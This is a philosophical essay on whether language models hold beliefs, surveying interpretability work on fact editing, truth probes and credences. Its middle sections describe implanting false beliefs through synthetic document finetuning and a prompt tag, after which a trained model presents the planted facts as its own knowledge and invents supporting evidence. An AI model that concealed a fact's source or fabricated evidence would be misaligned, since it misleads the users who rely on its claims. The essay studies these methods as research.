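Meng and colleagues noticed that their edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" left "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as it was, so they needed two edits to change both. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the same pattern in ordinary training, where models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and named it the *reversal curse*. For example, a model that reads many times that the mayor of Oldbridge is Marta Quill (both names are invented) may learn to name the mayor of Oldbridge but still be unable to say which town Marta Quill is mayor of.

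*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states the failure more exactly than the shorthand "A is B" does. A model trained on a fact *A R B*, where *R* is a relation, fails to get from *B* to *A* by the inverse relation *R⁻¹*. Swapping *A* and *B* in a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, Canberra is a city, but a model asked to name a city can correctly name a different one.

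The reversal curse at first looks like strong evidence that models store sentences rather than facts. The two sentences about the mayor are true in exactly the same possibilities, so Stalnaker counts them as expressing one belief. Similarly, a map that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy already shows Fitzroy west of Collingwood. A model that learns one sentence about the mayor without the other seems to have stored the words in the order it read them.

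But a stored sentence about Marta Quill would contain her name, and a system that could search its sentences for her name would find it. The model seems more like a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but hard to find a name from a number. ROME's lookup table works the same way, since the subject is the key and the object is only part of the value. People have the same trouble, as Jack did with Beatrice Ogden's name and apartment number, and nobody concludes from this that his memory consists of English sentences.

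Later work supports the idea that the difficulty is one of direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled training experiments that tested whether the cause was a failure to understand inverse relations or a bias towards the order of words in training. The results pointed to word order. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. Language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right are also less prone to the curse, so the curse isn't a general limit on what a neural network can believe. But a model that has to read a fact in both orders may have learned two separate associations where a map would need only one change.

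### Cakes at 450 degrees

ROME inserts a fact by a route that no model uses when it learns. Another way to give a model a false belief is to train it on a lot of text that treats the belief as true, a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some of the facts concerned events too recent for the model to know about. Others ranged from an invented story about a golfer refusing to change tours, to a subtle error about Roman concrete, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

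They then measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts. The first is generality. A model that believes cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, not 350, should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also consider that figure when asked about safety in commercial bakeries or a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Second, to test robustness, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for truths.

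Synthetic documents did well on all three parts, except with the most absurd facts. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three, even though the researchers split each story into single claims and edited every one into the model. Without changing the weights, a persuasive prompt often got the model to use the false fact in its tasks, but the model tended to abandon it when challenged. In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on six of the false facts. Up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking before each answer did not reliably undo them.

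The generality results look like the wide effects that state-level theorists would expect from a real change of belief. But each set of documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including background and likely consequences, so some of the spread may come from training on the consequences themselves. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety of the documents mattered a great deal, and that training on paraphrases of the description generalised less well. Training on varied documents of this kind is a good way to produce a stable pattern of dispositions, but we can't tell from it whether one stored item underlies them.

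The pattern had some exceptions. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Lewis could describe this as two fragments, one for solving problems and one for criticising texts. Sentence-level theorists could suppose that the model stores both the inverse cube law and the correct inverse square law, and retrieves one or the other depending on the task.

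Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to make a model believe new false facts without retraining it for each one. They put a false fact inside a special tag at the start of the prompt, followed it with a document that assumed the fact, and trained the small model Qwen3-8B on many such pairs. They then tested the model with new false facts in the tag. They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, 9 percent of the untrained model's responses met this standard. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after 10,000, though the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts.

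The untrained model often went along with the fact too, but it nearly always mentioned where the fact had come from. After training, the model presented the fact as its own knowledge, made up supporting evidence and sometimes dismissed the truth as out of date. The tag had become something like a belief box, in that the model used any sentence put there as a premise across many tasks. However, the model gave up these facts under pressure more easily than a model trained on each fact separately. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag, and they warn that this makes it harder to interpret the model's failure to mention it. The experiment shows that training can make a network treat sentences this way even without that reward, but not whether networks do so with what they learn from ordinary text.

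In the same comparison, models trained with the older method, on thousands of documents about a single false fact, became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. If training on one fact had only added one sentence to a list, it's hard to see why the models would have lost some of this ability.

### Who lives in Laos?

The evidence so far concerns facts that a model learned in training. Sentence-like structure is easier to find in how models represent text they have just read. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", a model has to keep track of who lives where, which a list of the four names wouldn't record.

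Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, worked out how the model Tulu-2-13B links people to facts about them. They trained one probe to recognise people's names in the activations and others to recognise countries, occupations and foods. To match people with countries, they used a component of the activations that is similar for things that belong together. If a text pairs Alice with Laos and Bob with Peru, this component is similar in the activations for Alice and Laos, and in those for Bob and Peru. It takes up about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in each layer. When the researchers swapped this component between two names, the model swapped their countries in its answers, so the component helped produce those answers.

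Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. Each text contained six facts. The overlap between the probes' list of facts and the true list, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.99 for templates, 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish. Asking the model directly gave 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78. The probes got all six facts right in 97 percent of the templates but only 55 percent of the stories and 26 percent of the Spanish texts.

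When they added "Always answer the opposite" to the beginning of the templates, the model's answers were completely right for only 7 percent of the texts, but the probes were still completely right for 98 percent. The model's activations correctly represented who lived where even when its answers were wrong.

This is evidence for two of the six marks of a language-like format that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list. The model represents Alice and Laos separately, and it can pair either representation with something else without changing what that representation stands for. The evidence for predicates is weaker. Every country in these texts is where someone lives, so the researchers could supply "lives in" themselves whenever the probes matched a person with a country. The method could not distinguish living in Laos from being homesick for it. The probes also had trouble telling the second and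 third people apart when a text mentioned three. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probes for whole propositions find only the ones a researcher thought to look for, and that building propositions from separately detected concepts partly solves this.

Tracking facts is harder for a model when they change partway through the text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models stories about seven boxes, each followed by a question about what one box contained. A story might put a peach in Box 1 and a jar in Box 2, add a watch to Box 1 and then remove the jar. Someone with a mental map of the boxes would update it at each step. Tang and colleagues looked for such a map in CodeLlama-13B by training probes on its activations at the end of the question. The probes identified whether an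 object was in the box named in the question with nearly 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50. When the probes had to identify which box each mentioned object was in, accuracy stayed below 30 percent, where guessing would give about 12. The researchers also found no updated box contents at the points in the story where the changes happened. The model seems to gather the relevant statements only when it reaches the question.

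Consulting separate statements on demand is closer to the sentence-level picture than to an up-to-date map. But the model handled removal by attaching a kind of tag to the jar, which made the model less likely to mention a jar at all. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes, and the models made them. The sentence "The jar is not in Box 2" denies only one statement. Being able to negate one statement at a time is among the clearest advantages of sentences over maps, and the model lacked that ability here.

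### One cause behind a family of answers

The experiments suggest that models have separate inner states that affect particular answers, but few of these states look like whole sentences. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes them with Martin Davies's notion of *tacit knowledge*, which lies between *explicit* knowledge and mere *conformity*. A database has explicit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it stores a statement of that fact and looks it up. A system merely conforms to the fact if it gives the right answers, whatever produces them. Tacit knowledge requires more than right answers, but it doesn't require a stored statement.

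Two networks could both answer "Paris" to a hundred differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, but work differently inside. The first has memorised a hundred separate pairs of questions and answers. The second uses a single internal mechanism to answer all hundred questions, which Davies calls a *causal common factor*. Only the second network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can distinguish the networks by intervening on them, because changing one memorised pair changes one answer, while changing the common factor changes all hundred.

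Davies set two further conditions. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, which is easy to grant for English sentences. And inputs that call for the same mechanism must share some physical property that triggers it. Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail this second condition because, as with Smolensky's coffee, the pattern for a word varies with its context. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to match exactly. Language models represent similar words by similar lists of numbers, and that similarity may be enough to trigger the same mechanism. This seems right as a reply to Davies, but similarity alone is a loose standard. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so their lists are probably similar too, even though a model needs to treat the two words differently.

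Budding's main evidence is that a single ROME edit changes the answers to many paraphrases and leaves most other answers alone, as we would expect if the edit had reached a common factor. She calls this evidence preliminary. The edits are imperfect, Hase and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether tracing finds the right place, and a common factor might be spread over several layers. Hase and colleagues' results also raise the more basic problem that, if an edit can override a fact instead of replacing it, ROME may create a common factor where there was none. For example, editing the network that memorised a hundred pairs could give it a single new mechanism that makes it answer every question about the Eiffel Tower as if the tower were in Rome. The third run of causal tracing is better evidence here because it restores an activation that the model produced itself, but it usually tests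 one prompt at a time.

Even so, tacit knowledge is a useful middle position. It gives beliefs the separate causal roles that Ramsey and colleagues thought everyday explanations require, so it could make sense of the claim that a model answered "Canberra" because it believed that Canberra is the capital. It doesn't require an inner sentence, so a dispositionalist could accept it as an account of what underlies a model's dispositions. But the causes may not match the propositions we use to report beliefs. If a model uses one mechanism to recall Canberra when given Australia and another to recall Australia when given Canberra, it could have two pieces of tacit knowledge where Stalnaker would find a single belief, and it could lose one piece while keeping the other.

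## What do detectors of true and false sentences find inside models?

Many researchers have looked for a difference in a model's activations between sentences it treats as true and sentences it treats as false, whatever they are about. Such a difference would be more general than a mechanism for recalling a single fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. If it exists, an investigator could use it to check whether a model takes Canberra to be the capital of Australia without having to trust the model's answers.

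### Building a truth probe

Researchers look for this difference with probes, the small classifiers that read some property from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual way to build one for truth:

1. Collect sentences that are clearly true or clearly false, and label them.
2. Run the language model on each sentence and record the activations at the last word, in one of the later layers.
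3. Train the probe to predict the labels from these activations alone, without access to the sentences.
4. Test it on new sentences, preferably about other subjects.

They use the last word because information in these networks flows only forwards. The activations for "The" in "The earth is round" can't reflect anything that comes after it.

One simple kind of probe uses the difference between two averages. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference, (2, 0), gives a direction from false to true. If a new sentence produces (2.5, 4), we subtract the midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1), which leaves (0.5, 3). We then multiply each number by the matching number in the direction and add the products, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1. This is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as true. Real activations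 have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that such a probe should ideally find a mechanism by which a model can "internally tag a sentence as true or false" and then use the tag in working out what to write. This resembles the sentence-level account, in which a stored sentence is marked as accepted, except that here the researcher supplies the sentence and the procedure doesn't require the model to have stored it. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers might also study how a model represents possibility, "in a way that is more natively propositional", which would be closer to Stalnaker's picture of belief.

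### The trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. They labelled 6,084 sentences on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, and the probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on the model LLaMA 30B and got similar results, with accuracy ranging from about 70 percent for chemical elements to 97 percent for capital cities.

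Hardly any of these sentences contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann turned sentences like "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from above 80 percent on the original scientific facts to about 40 percent on the negated ones. When they added the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent, and guessing would give about 50. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored below 20 percent, since it would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original. So the probes responded to negation in some way, but they weren't detecting truth.

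Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. If the probe's outputs for the two are *p⁺* and *p⁻*, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

*(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first part is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second part discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also makes the outputs useless as credences. The two parts total 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

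Burns and colleagues often got more than 80 percent accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. On LLaMA 30B, however, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes came close to the lowest possible training loss and still got only 50 to 57 percent of the sentences right. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect "not". The method also has a deeper problem, because many properties other than truth meet its requirement that probabilities add up to 1. The probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, for example, adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't both.

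Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success in 2023. They found directions in activations that separated true from false sentences and often worked on quite different kinds of sentence. Shifting a model's activations along such a direction could also change its answers about whether a sentence was true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their probes with classifiers that saw only the wording of the sentences. After training on sentences comparing the sizes of two numbers, the probes classified 97 percent of sentences about Spanish–English translation correctly, while the wording-only classifiers got 49 percent right. This makes it very unlikely that the probes were just picking up patterns in the words.

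But a probe trained only on "larger than" sentences scored 7 percent on "smaller than" sentences in a model with 13 billion weights. The probe was probably detecting whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" sentence true but a "smaller than" sentence false. In a model with 70 billion weights, the score was 55 percent, close to guessing.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for the trouble with negation. They argued that truth affects activations along two directions. The first, *t_G*, is the same for all sentences, while the second, *t_P*, reverses when a sentence contains a negation:

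*activations ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P*

Here *μ* is the average for sentences of that type, *τ* is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Among plain sentences, truth and falsity differ along *t_G + t_P*, so a probe trained only on those will use that combined direction. For a true negated sentence, its score is

*(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²*

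If the lengths of *t_G* and *t_P* are 2 and 3, this is 4 − 9 = −5, and the probe classifies the sentence as false. If the lengths are equal, the result is 0, which doesn't favour either answer. A researcher who trains on both kinds of sentence can separate the two directions and use *t_G* alone. *Social Priors* (2026) did this for 15 models. A random true sentence scored higher than a random false one 94 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. But with a threshold that let through only 1 percent of false sentences, the probe typically recognised just half of the true ones.

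### Four standards

A probe may sort sentences correctly without having found anything that counts as belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging this by how well a representation meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them have to be true. The unlabelled probes on LLaMA 30B failed this requirement, since they did little better than chance. Researchers can easily test accuracy on sentences about capital cities, but not on "Humans have free will", because nobody can label it with confidence. A probe trained only on settled questions might therefore detect something like "true and easy to verify online" or "asserted in textbooks". There is also a tension in training a belief detector on the truth,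 because the probe should classify a false sentence as true when the model believes it, but training penalizes it for doing so. Herrmann and Levinstein regard true beliefs as a starting point for finding false ones.

A coherent representation classifies sentences with the same meaning in the same way, and its classifications of sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" are logically consistent. The probe that handled "larger than" but reversed "smaller than" fails this test badly. Herrmann and Levinstein want the measurement to concern the state of the world that a sentence describes, so that "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same result. To the extent that a representation passes, it seems to track something more like one of Stalnaker's propositions than a sentence.

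Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested coherence by checking whether one sentence changed a probe's output on the next. For example, the input would state that "December is during the winter for New York" is correct, or that it is incorrect, and then that days in New York are shortest in December. If a model treats its input as true, the first statement should raise or lower the probe's output on the second. If it relies on its own assessment of the first sentence, the output should stay the same. Either result would be coherent, but they found that unrelated sentences, and even strings of random letters, often affected the output too, in models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

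Uniformity requires the same representation of truth to work for every subject. It would fail if the direction representing truth in sentences about cities were at right angles to the one for sentences about plants. The evidence is mixed. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so probes trained on one task did not transfer to another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the formality of medical questions made little difference, but negation and a change of source text caused failures. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues note in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that many studies use artificial sentences, which makes it hard to know how well their probes would work on text a model writes itself.

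There may be some order behind the variation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared the truth directions for different categories of statement in fourteen models. The directions were arranged similarly in every pair of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a method could work across topics even though no single direction did, if researchers had a theory of where to look for each kind of belief. They admit that uniformity is partly a demand for something researchers can use, and that it goes against the spirit of accounts on which belief needs no inner representation. I think a failure of uniformity is therefore no objection to the state-level account, because a model that tracked the truth differently for each topic could still have all the dispositions of a believer.

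Levinstein and Herrmann explain the last standard, use, with a story about an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can forecast prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe might extract the truth from a model in the same way, by combining activations that the model never combines. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) may describe a real example, since it reports models that encode which of two things causes the other but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers.

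To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and check whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which models tended to take back an answer when a probe indicated that they took it to be wrong. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" made them retract far more, and pushing towards "right" made them retract less. Schouten and colleagues also found that moving the activations for the first sentence of a pair along the truth direction shifted the verdict on the second. This is better evidence than a changed answer to "True or false?", because it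 suggests that the model uses its verdict on one sentence in judging another.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to models that generate text from left to right, as chatbots do. It used linear probes on the activations that run through the whole network and on single attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was moderate. The results for single heads were especially encouraging.

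Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays roughly the right causal role. This is reasonable, but the four results are not equally strong evidence. Training a probe on varied data favours whatever the subjects have in common, so the probe's consistency is weaker evidence for uniformity than if it had been trained on one subject and succeeded on another. Moderate coherence is also a problem for the view that the truth direction reveals a single picture of the world, because a total belief state is always coherent on Stalnaker's definition.

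### Belief or something like it

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes are too coarse to establish belief even if they meet all four standards. A model might pragmatically accept what it says, treating it as true for some purpose without believing it. Like belief, pragmatic acceptance can guide behaviour, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas pragmatic acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to match "true" and "false" labels gives no information about this difference. Nor can it show whether a model's beliefs are fragmented, since that would be visible only in how they vary between situations.

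Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they bring with them. In a well-known study of a small network that learned to play the board game Othello, researchers got very different results when they looked for "black" and "white" squares than when they looked for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe for truth might succeed because the model represents what experts widely believe. Friedman and Duede would rather start by observing how a model's behaviour changes with its training, instructions, conversation and available tools.

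This is a good objection to testing probes on isolated sentences, but it is less convincing against probes in general, because researchers can vary the context and apply a probe each time. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They first found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, but it reversed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The direction may have represented only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one to indicate the facts on questions both with and without the opposite-day instruction.

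They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. The new direction stayed roughly the same on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). It made little difference whether Gemma had produced the replies itself. A story presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. When two chatbots argued for and against their own consciousness, the reading swung back and forth with the argument.

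These results are what we might expect from fragmented beliefs, but they have other explanations. The model may have been playing a part, or the direction may have stopped representing factuality in that conversation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem with probes trained only on contexts in which a model gives the answer it has been told to give. Such data may not distinguish that answer from the true one, so the probe can fail in a new context even though another linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations. A reversed reading is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model's beliefs have changed.

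Probes are more informative alongside behavioural tests. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical characters, then tested it on false claims that those characters would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a probe scale where the average false sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on in-character conversations raised the claims' score by only 0.05, to 0.43. When someone challenged the claims, the model defended them only 14 percent of the time. It had learned to talk like the characters with little change in what the probe detected. However, the claims scored about 0.38 even before the training, which is high for falsehoods, so the probe may partly respond to how often people have asserted something.

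A more thorough method, which trained the model on a written account of each character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character, raised the score by 0.12. The model then defended the claims 62 percent of the time and relied on them in 70 percent of the questions where they made a difference. A dispositionalist would say that the model had come much closer to believing the claims, while someone who identifies belief with position along the truth direction would say that it had come only slightly closer. The probe can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether what it measures is belief.

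### Reading sentences off a state

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal for this kind of research, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes as they changed. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that *p* arguably also believes that *p* or *q*, for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

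Truth probes fall well short of this. They need someone to supply the sentences, and they don't distinguish a belief from a goal or a supposition. They show only that activations carry information, so researchers need interventions to find out whether the model uses it. They also detect judgments, which are active states, rather than lasting beliefs like those a person keeps while asleep. In a language model, the equivalent of a lasting belief would be in the weights, but a truth probe gets a reading only when someone runs the model on a sentence.

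Chalmers says that his programme doesn't require a language of thought. He wants the log to cover map-like states as well, and he adopts Lewis's idea that its entries could use sentences of *our* language to state what the subject believes. With the Othello network, for example, researchers trained a probe to tell from the activations whether square e4 held a black tile. When they changed the activations so that the probe indicated a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The network clearly represents the board, but it could do so with something like a diagram, from which an observer can read many sentences.

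The machine with eight switches, one for each of the dog's possibilities, is a more exact example. A linear probe could detect whether the machine has the information that there is food in the bowl by adding up switches 5 to 8 and checking that the total is zero. The probe would pass a test of accuracy, because it would be right every time. It would also pass a test of use, because turning on switch 5 would change what the machine did about the food. It would pass both tests even though no switch means that there is food in the bowl.

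Sentence-level theorists can reply that a general truth direction is different, because a truth probe classifies sentences about any subject, while the probe for the switches reads only one proposition. Field and Fodor thought that accepting is the same relation whatever a sentence is about, so on their account we should expect a single direction that marks all the sentences a model accepts. The experiment by Schouten and colleagues suggests that a model can use a sentence marked as true as a premise for judging the next one. For sentences already in the context, this comes fairly close to Fodor's belief box.

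A truth probe reveals much less about what the model believed before it read the sentences. When Stalnaker's Angus answers the question about Edinburgh from his mental map, a probe of his brain might find a clear mark of "true" at the end of the question, though he had stored no such sentence. A language model could likewise judge "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true by using information stored in its weights in another form. To find a sentence the model already accepted, researchers would have to look while it was using the fact without having read it, for instance while booking a flight for someone who wanted to visit the Australian parliament. In that case, a truth probe would have no sentence to classify unless the researcher supplied one.

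## Does one underlying state explain a model's varied answers?

A researcher can collect many of a model's answers and test whether a single hidden quantity accounts for them all, instead of testing one sentence at a time. If a person is fairly sure it will rain, they will say so, pack an umbrella and refuse to bet on sunshine. Someone who saw only the bets could make a good guess at what that person would say.

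### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ran this test on nine language models with three kinds of problem. The medical problem was whether a patient with a given profile had chronic kidney disease. The second problem came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and was whether a particular player was a werewolf. The scientific problem was which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response. Each kind of problem had 500 cases, and each case came with sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

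Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, a prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 percent. Another offered a bet that would win 2 points if the patient was ill and lose 1 point otherwise. A third made missing a sick patient twice as costly as screening a healthy one. These amount to the same decision for anyone who cares only about the average result. With a credence of *p* that the patient is ill, the bet is worth

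*2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1*

points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted this formula:

*log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *α* and *β* can differ between prompts but not between cases, and *β* must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to screen. Without such restrictions, any behaviour would pass the test, because a flexible enough rule could encode it in a single number.

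After fitting the formula on some cases, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Predictions for the strongest models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference.

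For the strongest models, the formula also predicted well when Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of framing a decision and tested it on the third, or did the same with the three kinds of problem. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Many of these models also acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the action as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

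Wilder argues in an essay on the psychology of language models that talk of beliefs is useful when we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it acts roughly as a rational agent with those beliefs would. Predictability alone would prove little, since a clock is predictable too. The hidden number meets Wilder's condition because it is related to bets, costs and thresholds much as a credence should be. This is about the best kind of evidence interpretationists could have, though it covers only isolated decisions about yes-or-no questions.

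The result fits the state-level account in another way. The sixteen prompts were separate, so nothing passed from one answer to the next, and each told the model to reason before answering. The number *z* therefore describes what the model was disposed to conclude whenever it read about that patient, and it need not correspond to anything the model stored.

However, a sentence-level theorist would predict the same result. Suppose that each time the model reads the profile, it forms an inner sentence that means "This patient has kidney disease", tags it with a confidence of 0.2, and compares that number with the threshold the prompt implies. One number per case would again predict all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder leave open what kind of internal state produces the behaviour, and their test could not settle this because each *z* concerns a single proposition. A total belief state covers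 many propositions at once, so the two accounts are easier to tell apart by asking about several related ones. For example, a model with separate tags might give "The patient has kidney disease or diabetes" a lower number than "The patient has kidney disease", which is impossible if both probabilities come from one set of possibilities.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checked language models' probabilities against three requirements: the probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 1, a narrower claim should never be more probable than a broader one that it entails, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When the questions came in different conversations, the answers frequently broke all three rules. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but there a model can make its later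 numbers fit its earlier ones. The paper also found that models that didn't reason before answering were poor at updating their probabilities on new evidence.

Conflicts among a model's stated probabilities are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result, and we would expect both if the model had separate confidence tags. Each tag could be steady enough to predict many decisions about one patient, even if nothing made the tags agree. But fragmented belief states could also produce such conflicts, as could a coherent state that the model translates badly into numbers. People's stated probabilities conflict too. The conflicts may become rarer as models grow. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

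Stated probabilities can also leave out information that affects a model's decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease and recommends treatment for 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill, compared with 10 of the others, the model's choices contained information that its probabilities didn't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proved that no agent in a broad class of roughly rational agents could truly hold the stated beliefs and choose this way, whatever it wanted. They found such gaps in four medical settings, though the gaps were small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on their inferred number and also found that capable models' choices contained little information beyond it. A model's reported confidence is therefore good evidence about the state that guides its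 choices, but it isn't always a complete description of it.

### Belief states in activations

It is easier to test whether anything inside a network corresponds to such a state when we know exactly what the network ought to believe at each moment. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) arranged this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by training small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings of symbols from an artificial source. The source is always in one of several hidden states, and its current state affects which symbol it produces and which state it moves to next. The network receives only the symbols.

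Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and an observer starts out thinking them equally likely. The next symbol is an X, which has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the source was in state A is now

*(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73*

If the source has a 10 percent chance of switching states before the next symbol, the observer should then lower this probability from 0.73 to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68. An ideal observer repeats both steps after every symbol. Shai and colleagues call the observer's current probabilities a belief state. It is a small version of the total belief state that Stalnaker and Lewis had in mind, with the source's hidden states as the only possibilities.

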